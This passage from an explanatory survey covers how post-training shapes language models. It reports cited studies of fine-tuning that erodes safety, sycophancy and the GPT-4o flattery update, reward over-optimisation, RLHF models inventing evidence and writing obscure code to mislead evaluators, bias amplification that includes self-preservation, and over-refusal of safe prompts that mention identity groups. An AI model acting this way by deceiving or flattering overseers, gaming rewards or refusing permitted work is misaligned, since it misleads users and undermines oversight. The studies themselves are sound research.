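|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
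| Qwen 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

*Answers marked harmful before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on each task, for the version with the best accuracy on the task (Vishnubhotla and colleagues).*

The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in 5. The two largest increases, for the Qwen models trained on multiple-choice questions, are probably mostly measurement errors. Those models had learned to answer with a single letter, even when a prompt asked for harmful help. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter is very unlikely to help anyone do harm. Without the multiple-choice column, the largest increase is under 8 points, and the largest change in either direction is an improvement of almost 22 points.

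Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the training data and less common later, while accuracy on the task kept rising. A study that stopped after one pass would therefore tend to find more damage to safety than a customer would see after training for the best accuracy. Nobody yet knows why harmful answers became less common with further training.

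The choice of safety test could reverse the conclusion. After fine-tuning on maths, Llama 8B scored as safer than the original on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another. Scores from a classifier that marked whether a model complied with a request sometimes moved in the opposite direction from Llama Guard's, since a model can respond to an unsafe request without giving harmful help.

Methods for protecting safety behaviour also had mixed results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried SafeLoRA, which adjusts some of the fine-tuning changes to keep them closer to the difference between a base model and its safety-trained version. For Llama 8B trained on maths, it reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. For Qwen 8B trained on science, the most accurate version with SafeLoRA was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning and gave more harmful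 answers (9.7% compared with 5.7%).

### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a general explanation for the loss of safety behaviour. Pretraining uses far more data than post-training, and they argue that a model therefore keeps its fit to the pretraining text and loses its fit to the post-training data. They call this elasticity, by analogy with two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

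Let D₁ be the amount of pretraining data and D₂ the amount of post-training data. When further training disturbs the model, its divergence from each dataset changes by an amount that is inversely proportional to the dataset's size:

D₁ × (change in divergence from pretraining data) ≈ D₂ × (change in divergence from post-training data)

If there were 10,000 times as much pretraining data, the model's fit to the post-training data would get worse 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues derive this by treating the model as an ideal program for compressing all the datasets together. Real developers train on one dataset after another, and the order matters because even a few examples can have a large effect if they come last. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect some drift, but it is less useful for predicting how much.

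In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning. They trained later versions on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers written by later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, but some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The result may also have a simpler explanation than a tendency for the model to return to its pretrained state. A later version has already trained on the data that produced the earlier one, while the earlier version hasn't seen the later data, so the backward direction should be easier anyway.

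In a more convincing experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline was steep at first and then slowed. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. Among models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in versions of a small model that had more pretraining.

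This shows that a few harmful examples can quickly undo a lot of safety training. It is weaker evidence that models return to their pretraining behaviour, because the unsafe answers pushed them in a harmful direction anyway. A test with harmless examples would separate the two explanations better, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found mixed results in that case, with some models becoming safer. If there is a general pull towards pretraining behaviour, other effects of fine-tuning can evidently outweigh it.

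### Who needs to worry about what a model could do?

In a closed service, a model's behaviour in use generally matters more than what someone could make it do, because users can send prompts but can't change the weights. If a model knows how to make a poison and never tells anyone, the knowledge does no harm. The company can also add filters, watch for misuse and replace the model. But some of what remains after training can still affect behaviour in use. Dialect prejudice would affect ordinary users without anyone attacking the model, and a planted behaviour needs only a prompt containing its trigger.

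Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further without the developer's filters or permission. The developer's safety tests then apply only to the version it released. Ji and colleagues warn that better methods for reversing safety training would make open models much easier to misuse. The danger depends on what the model has kept. An attacker gains almost nothing by restoring its ability to swear, since plenty of other models already do, but restoring its willingness to explain how to make a weapon could be serious.

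Customers who fine-tune a model usually don't want to undo its safety training. They care about how their own version behaves, which the original developer hasn't tested. They need to test it themselves after choosing the settings that work best for their task, and to read some of the answers instead of relying only on a classifier's score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format the model will use for its task. If a model answers only with single letters, it may give a meaningless reply to an ordinary harmful request but could still give a harmful answer to the same request written as a multiple-choice question.

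## What else does preference training change?

People comparing two answers respond to more than helpfulness and harm. They may prefer an answer because it agrees with them, sounds confident or resembles other things they have read. The label records only which answer they chose, so preference training can strengthen these qualities along with the ones the developer wanted.

### Agreeing with the user

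Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants gave a poem or an argument better feedback if the user claimed to like it, and worse if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

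All five assistants had learned from human feedback, but that doesn't prove the feedback was to blame. Sharma's team therefore had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then predicted people's choices with one weight w for each feature:

P(A beats B) = σ( Σ wᵢ fᵢ )

Here fᵢ is 1 if A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also chosen more often. The preferences therefore favored both agreement and truth, which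 conflict only when the user is wrong.

To study that conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and scored answers to them with the reward model used for Claude 2. A sycophantic answer outscored a bare correction 95% of the time. This exaggerates the problem, because the researchers picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections included no explanation. Corrections with an explanation usually outscored the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were judging replies to somebody else's belief, so they were probably persuaded by good arguments rather than flattery.

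### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate what happens next, using the ideal solution in which training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β). Let a be the chance that the starting model agrees with a user's false belief. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers and M₀ the average over the others. Then

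change in the chance of agreeing = a (1 − a) (M₁ − M₀) / Z

Suppose agreeing answers score 0.5 higher than corrections and β is 0.5. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training will agree 54% of the time afterward, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree 2.7% of the time. In percentage points, the bias increases agreement most where the starting model was undecided.

Training can make agreement more common even if corrections score higher on average. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −0.5 and the other 10%, which are very charming, score 3. The agreeing answers average −0.15. With a β of 10, M₁ is 0.99 and M₀ is 1, so training makes agreement slightly rarer. With a β of 1, M₁ is 2.55 and agreement becomes more common, because the charming answers contribute most of M₁.

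Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers endorsing the user's mistake and 64 correcting it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling made answers more sycophantic on those prompts as N grew, and less sycophantic on the rest.

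This may explain why Sharma's team got mixed results from optimisation. Best-of-N with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning made the model give sycophantic feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of β log(M₁/M₀), applied where M₁ is larger, stops agreement from increasing and otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. In the first example the penalty is 0.5, equal to the advantage that agreement had. They did not train a model this way, which would require a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. The trained model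 might also learn to agree in ways the detector misses. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

In a simpler approach, Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. In the exchange, the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-N then picked less sycophantic answers, though the improvement on the misconceptions was modest. When the ordinary Claude 2 reward model selected from 4,096 answers written by a deliberately sycophantic model, about 75% of the hardest misconceptions remained uncorrected. A perfect judge would have left about 25% uncorrected, presumably those for which none of the 4,096 answers was truthful.

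### How much do people's labels favour agreement?

Agreement is often the right response, so a study that counts all of it as sycophancy will overestimate how sycophantic a model is. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) first judged whether each user's claim was valid, then scored how strongly each answer endorsed it. A language model did the grading, and on a test set it matched the majority of three human labelers 92% of the time.

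| Preference data | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Arena users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

*Agreeableness of preferred answers compared with rejected ones (Bhattacharjee and colleagues). Community Alignment has annotators in five countries.*

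Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people only weakly favour agreeable answers, and often do so where agreement is appropriate. The second conclusion fits Anthropic's data better than Arena's. Among Arena users, the more agreeable answer had a 14-point advantage when the user made a valid factual claim, and a 23-point advantage when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In Community Alignment, the less agreeable answer was slightly favoured for those invalid claims. Arena users judge answers to their own prompts, and Shapira's team conjecture that this makes labels more sycophantic, because people with a mistaken belief will tend to choose the answer that shares it.

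A weak preference in the labels can still have a strong effect. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the comparisons in Anthropic's data. If the answers differed in no other way, a reward model would learn a reward gap of about 0.35 between them. Fully optimizing for that reward at InstructGPT's β of 0.02 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 50 million. Real training stops far short of that, and much of the agreement is deserved. But Bhattacharjee's team did not train any models on these labels, so they can't rule out a large effect.

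Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem, because written criteria can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 values likely to cause trouble and trained a small Llama model on each, once with criteria that emphasised the value and once with criteria that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite, a gap of 3 points, up from 0.3 after 10 steps. Randomly chosen values moved the rate in either direction, so although careless criteria can increase inappropriate agreement, the result doesn't show that they usually do.

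The same researchers tested 14 commercial and open models on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so modern post-training doesn't always make a model very sycophantic. Models agreed most with users who seemed unwilling to hear another view, at an average rate of 34.2%, compared with 14.0% for the most open users. Adding a paragraph about the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini.

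### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI does not describe retraining the model without the new reward, which would have shown how much the ratings contributed.

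OpenAI's tests before release had looked good too. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but their approval was unlikely to reveal a fault that came from trying to please them. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which it did within days and credits with reducing much of the harm. Fully restoring the earlier version took about 24 hours. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good. It had already promised changes to its training techniques in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Neither post gives measurements, so outsiders can't tell from them how well the changes worked.

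### When the score rises and quality falls

Some answers score highly only because the reward model overrates them. The harder a developer optimises for the score, the more of these answers the language model will give. This is called over-optimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Tracking the effect with human judges would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. When they optimised a language model for a smaller reward model's score, that score kept rising, but the gold model's score for the answers peaked and then fell.

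Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let R be the gain in gold score. Two formulas fitted the results well:

Best-of-N: R = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, values chosen for illustration, best-of-N works best at d = 2.5, which means picking from about 1,400 answers. With more answers than that, the chosen answer gets a higher score from the reward model but is worse on average.

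Random errors in the scores can't easily explain the decline. If each score were true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise with the same variance as quality, quality would keep rising, half as fast as the score. The reward model must have errors of some other kind. For example, it may badly overrate kinds of answers that were rare in its training data.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early, because quality depended on how far the model had moved and not on the size of the penalty. They warn that other settings might give a different result. That effect is still useful, since people rated InstructGPT's answers poorly when OpenAI removed the penalty. This suggests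 that over-optimisation also occurs when the true judges are human.

DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Collecting more preference labels helps, and it has become easier to plan. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to fit a law that includes the amount of preference data, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Developers still need a trustworthy measure of quality, because the reward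 model's score alone does not show when quality peaks.

### More convincing, but no more correct

Human judges make mistakes too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training leads a model to exploit them. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators, who could consult the story, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second experiment, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by another model was correct.

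RLHF raised evaluators' approval of the model's answers to story questions by 9.4 points when the reward model was trained on Arena votes, and by 6.0 points when it was trained on judgements of arguments for such answers. It raised approval of the model's programs by 14.3 points. Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with the Arena reward, evaluators accepted 47% of the wrong answers before training and 70% after. The model trained on story questions invented or cherry-picked evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tend to try.

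In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model could rarely have learned to answer correctly. The software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received no story at all, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. When they gave the full stories to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason in writing, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only the version with the Arena reward and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

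The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it may fairly represent training on questions that neither the model nor the judge can answer. It also suggests giving the judge whatever is needed to check an answer. Detecting the deception afterwards looks harder. A probe that identifies planted sabotage in code almost perfectly did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues tried it on the misleading answers in their study.

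### A bias that comes with good answers

A judge that doesn't favor a bias can still reward it if the better answers happen to contain it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an extreme case. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a preference pair for each prompt.

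In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. People who labelled answers in the same way produced a similar imbalance (36% and 1.3%). When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 usually preferred the one without the word "AI", but the reward model trained on its labels gave the higher score to the answer with the word in 77% of such pairs.

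Across all kinds of prompts, PPO and DPO each raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to nearly 100%. Choosing the best of 16 answers (best-of-N sampling) raised it to 60%. The answers also got better, so a developer who measured only quality would have seen only an improvement. Best-of-N sampling amplified nine other biases, including sexism, praise for Tesla and a desire for self-preservation.

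The researchers call this alignment tampering because the model being trained influences the labels through its own answers. The model doesn't have to plan this, because the effect requires only a correlation between the bias and quality. When biased answers were only slightly better, choosing from 16 answers raised their share from 11% to 33%. When biased and unbiased answers were equally good, the biased share did not rise.

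Existing remedies that reduced the bias also limited the improvement in quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features kept the share of biased answers to 59% and 67% under PPO, but the trained models beat the starting model in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third design, the win rate passed 90%, but every answer was biased. Collecting new labels and retraining suppressed the bias by the fifth round, again with less improvement in quality. Even four independent reward models that penalized the keyword amplified it, because they correctly gave higher scores to the better answers. Hahm and colleagues also looked for answers that fall into two distinct clusters, but by their measure, more than half of this method's alarms were false.

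A developer who knows about a bias should be able to break its correlation with answer quality by comparing equally good answers with and without it, but an unknown bias is harder to address. Hahm's team trained the correlation in deliberately and leaves open whether correlations this strong arise on their own. Weaker ones may be common. The team cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues in which reward models trained to favour truthful statements also showed a political bias.

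### Less variety

A preference-trained model tends to give similar stories each time a user asks for one, even though the request has no single correct answer. Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar kinds of prompts better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but gave less varied answers. Models trained to write attacks also lose variety when developers reward them only for successful attacks.

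In the ideal solution, even a slight preference can greatly change what the model writes. Suppose people prefer one story to another 52.5% of the time, which is a gap of 0.1 in reward. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, training would multiply the odds of the preferred story over the other by e⁵, or about 148. The model would nearly always tell the preferred story, even though readers barely prefer it.

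*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) traces part of the loss to raters who favour familiar text. If q(y) is an answer's probability under the starting model, a liking for familiar text adds a term w log q(y) to the reward. Multiplying by exp(r/β) then gives

p*(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + w/β) × (the effect of everything else)

If w and β are both 0.02, training squares the original probabilities before rescaling them. Four equally funny jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would end up at 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. The rater's bias in this example is tiny, since the rater would prefer a joke ten times as probable as another only about 51% of the time.

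The paper's remedy is to ask the model for several answers and their probabilities instead of just one answer. This recovers some of the lost variety without retraining, which suggests that training left the less familiar answers in the model. A larger β would also preserve more variety, but it would weaken every other effect of the training, including the wanted ones.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

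A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages this, because its loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. A reward for correct answers encourages overconfidence. Suppose that on a certain kind of question the model can tell only that A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. If a correct answer earns 1 point, A earns 0.4 more than B on average, so the ideal solution at a β of 0.02 picks A almost every time, which makes the model nearly 100% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time.

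OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy. After post-training, the match was clearly worse.

The usual fix for overconfidence is to flatten the model's probabilities by a factor chosen using questions with known answers. This works well if the model is about equally overconfident everywhere, but a single factor can't correct a model that is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about history. Asking the model how sure it is also has limits. The assistants that Sharma's team tested sometimes abandoned correct answers under mild pressure, even when they had separately rated their confidence as high.

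### Worse results on other tasks

Before OpenAI mixed pretraining text back into the training, InstructGPT got worse at translation, at the reading comprehension tests SQuADv2 and DROP, and at HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a passage. Developers often call such losses an alignment tax.

Ouyang and colleagues report that, with the added text, InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on DROP and translation. They could judge the remedy only on the skills they tested, so they would not have noticed a loss in a skill that appears in neither the preference data nor the tests.

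## Whose judgements are trained in, and who does the work?

A preference-trained model learns the preferences of whoever supplied the labels. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned InstructGPT to a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

The labelers were contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases. Customers influenced the result through their prompts, but they weren't representative of the public either. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

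OpenAI also chose labelers partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements. This helps exclude careless workers, but also careful ones who disagree with the researchers.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of labelers, who supplied no training data. This group liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group did. Although the second group took no screening test, its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the first group. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so both rates are about halfway between chance and full agreement.

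This is only limited evidence that the model would suit other people, because the second group came from the same two companies and at least 96% of the data was in English. People who agree that InstructGPT follows instructions better than GPT-3 can also disagree about which jokes are offensive.

### Who finds what toxic?

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, compared three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who identified as neither. Each pool gave each of 25,500 news comments five ratings on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". A third of the comments were selected for mentioning African Americans and another third for mentioning LGBTQ people.

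On about 12% of the comments, the average rating from the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly. But not all of the disagreement comes from identity, because chance matters a good deal with only five ratings per pool. If ratings of the same comment had a standard deviation of one point, two pools drawn from the same population would differ by a point or more at least 11% of the time.

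The disagreements went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the averages. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and not significantly different from those of the African American pool. The largest gap was over threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool. But where these two pools disagreed strongly, the control pool found the comment toxic more often than the African American pool did. A developer therefore can't correct for the missing raters by making a classifier uniformly stricter.

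Raters' beliefs can matter more than their identity. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 social media posts and answered questions about their attitudes, including racist beliefs such as denying that racial inequality exists. The higher people scored on racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between raters.

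The raters' race made much less difference. On average, Black raters scored the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters scored them 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, raters with more racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings.

Sap and colleagues also asked raters about harmless posts in African American English. Raters with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white raters found the posts about equally offensive. Hiring a racially balanced team therefore doesn't guarantee balanced labels, since its members may still share the beliefs that affect their ratings most.

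Raters' beliefs may also affect the tools that measure toxicity. On anti-Black posts, Perspective API's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call this part of the work a pilot.

### How a 60/40 split becomes one label

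Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast. Toast A contains a swear word and toast B does not. Sixty percent of labelers belong to a group that finds A funnier, and the other 40% belong to a group that would be embarrassed to hear it.

To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. If 60% of labelers would prefer response A, a single contractor has a 60% chance of choosing it, and the label will look the same as if everyone had agreed. Recording the majority choice of 100 labelers hides the split even more, because the label will then almost always be A.

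A reward model trained on one label for each of many similar toasts can recover the 60/40 ratio. It scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But the labels don't show that there are two groups, because labelers who were all undecided and leaned slightly towards A would produce the same data.

Reinforcement learning can then turn this small gap into near certainty, as it does with two stories that readers like almost equally. In the ideal solution at InstructGPT's β, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of about 600 million, so the model almost never writes the toast that the minority prefers.

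How much this matters depends on whether the same people keep being outvoted. If every subject divided the labelers differently, each person would be outvoted about 40% of the time, but if the same two groups formed on every subject, the smaller one would be outvoted every time.

The label also does not record how much each person cares. Suppose 60 of 100 listeners prefer A, which gives each of them one unit of enjoyment but causes each of the other 40 five units of discomfort. A wins the vote even though it produces 60 units of enjoyment and 200 of discomfort.

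Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving a minority's preferences more weight when a text particularly affects that minority. If A had 60 votes and B had 40, doubling the minority's weight would give B 80 votes, and B would win. Somebody would still have to decide which group a text affects and how much extra weight is fair.

### What audits of the labels found

Developers had used Anthropic's published preference data, usually called the Helpful and Harmless dataset, to train more than 200 models by the time Chehbouni and colleagues audited it, many of them not Anthropic's own. The audit found many harmful or useless replies marked as less harmful, as well as a problem in how different groups of people are treated in the data.

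Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness half of the data, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpfulness half. A model could learn from this that some groups are dangerous subjects. To test this, the auditors took three older models with little or no previous safety training and trained one version of each on the helpfulness data, one on all the data, and one on all the data except conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms.

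| Model | Safe prompts: helpfulness data | Safe prompts: all data | Safe prompts: identity terms removed | Unsafe prompts: all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% |

*Share of prompts refused after training on each version of the data (Chehbouni and colleagues).*

The harmlessness data taught the models to refuse unsafe prompts, but also many safe ones. How often they refused safe prompts varied widely with the group mentioned. GPT-2 trained on all the data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% that contained the word "young" and 20% that contained "older". Removing conversations with identity terms from the training data reduced refusals for almost all the groups.

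The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they also counted replies that apologised for not understanding. This inflates the measured refusal rates, but it doesn't easily explain why the same question draws so many more apologies when it concerns African Americans. Larger models with more varied training probably make such crude associations less often. The experiment still shows that data collected to reduce harm can make a model less useful to the people hateful text most often targets.

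Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, checked whether a reward model had learned the labels in the same dataset. They scored all 160,800 pairs with an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project that had been trained on the data. In 26% of the pairs, the answer the human had rejected got the higher score. In 8% of the pairs, an earlier version of the model, not trained on this data, had agreed with the human's ranking, and training reversed it.

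A mismatch in a quarter of pairs is about what one would expect given how often people disagree. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other slightly more often than that. Revel and colleagues also found signs that many of the mismatches came from doubtful labels. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the same answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, it agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but in only 34% of those that the reward model got wrong both times.

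Two language models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a human labeler who chose differently was wrong. The labeler might have had a good reason that both models didn't account for. The dataset doesn't show which labels are errors, because a careless click and a sincere minority opinion produce the same label. A developer who deletes every label that differs from a model's will remove sincere opinions along with careless clicks.

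### Asking more people, in more detail

The most obvious response is to recruit a broader range of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. In late 2023 the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many on values or controversial subjects of their own choosing. They rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which the researchers recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

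PRISM keeps some of the information that a single label loses. The slider can show whether someone mildly or strongly dislikes an answer, and every rating is linked to an anonymous profile of the person who gave it, so minority views remain identifiable. However, people use the scale differently, as they do with any absolute rating. The participants also still skew white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English.

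Participants also described in their own words how an AI model should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, June 2026) sorts these answers by the values they mention. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. People also disagreed about guardrails and human-like behaviour, with some asking for them and others asking for none.

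The low percentages count only people who mentioned a value unprompted, and others may hold it too. The answers averaged 40 words, and people asked an open question mention whatever comes to mind first. Asked directly in PRISM's survey, people rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and a wide spread. The percentages are also rough, because sorting the written answers required judgement and two human coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49).

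Because models still make up facts, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale infer that current training methods fail to identify what people want. This doesn't follow, since a developer may know that users want accurate answers and still be unable to build a model that always gives them. Their stronger point is that many people distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do if asked, and a choice between two answers can't express such a conditional rule.

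### Fitting the model to the person

In July 2026, *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues) tried to give each user a suitable level of toxicity without retraining the model. The researchers estimated each person's sensitivity from their PRISM ratings. If a person gave answer i a rating ρᵢ out of 100, and Perspective gave it a toxicity score tᵢ, then

sensitivity = Σ (1 − ρᵢ/100) tᵢ / Σ (1 − ρᵢ/100)

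The answers a person disliked count for more. Suppose someone sees two answers, with toxicity scores of 0.4 and 0, and rates them 20 and 80. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so that person's sensitivity is 0.32. Someone who rates both answers 50 has a sensitivity of 0.20.

This measure is flawed because it also depends on which answers a person happened to see. If the more toxic answer had scored 0.6, the indifferent person would have a sensitivity of 0.30, almost the same as the person who strongly disliked toxicity. Diaconescu and colleagues describe their profiles as a proxy, and asking people directly would be safer.

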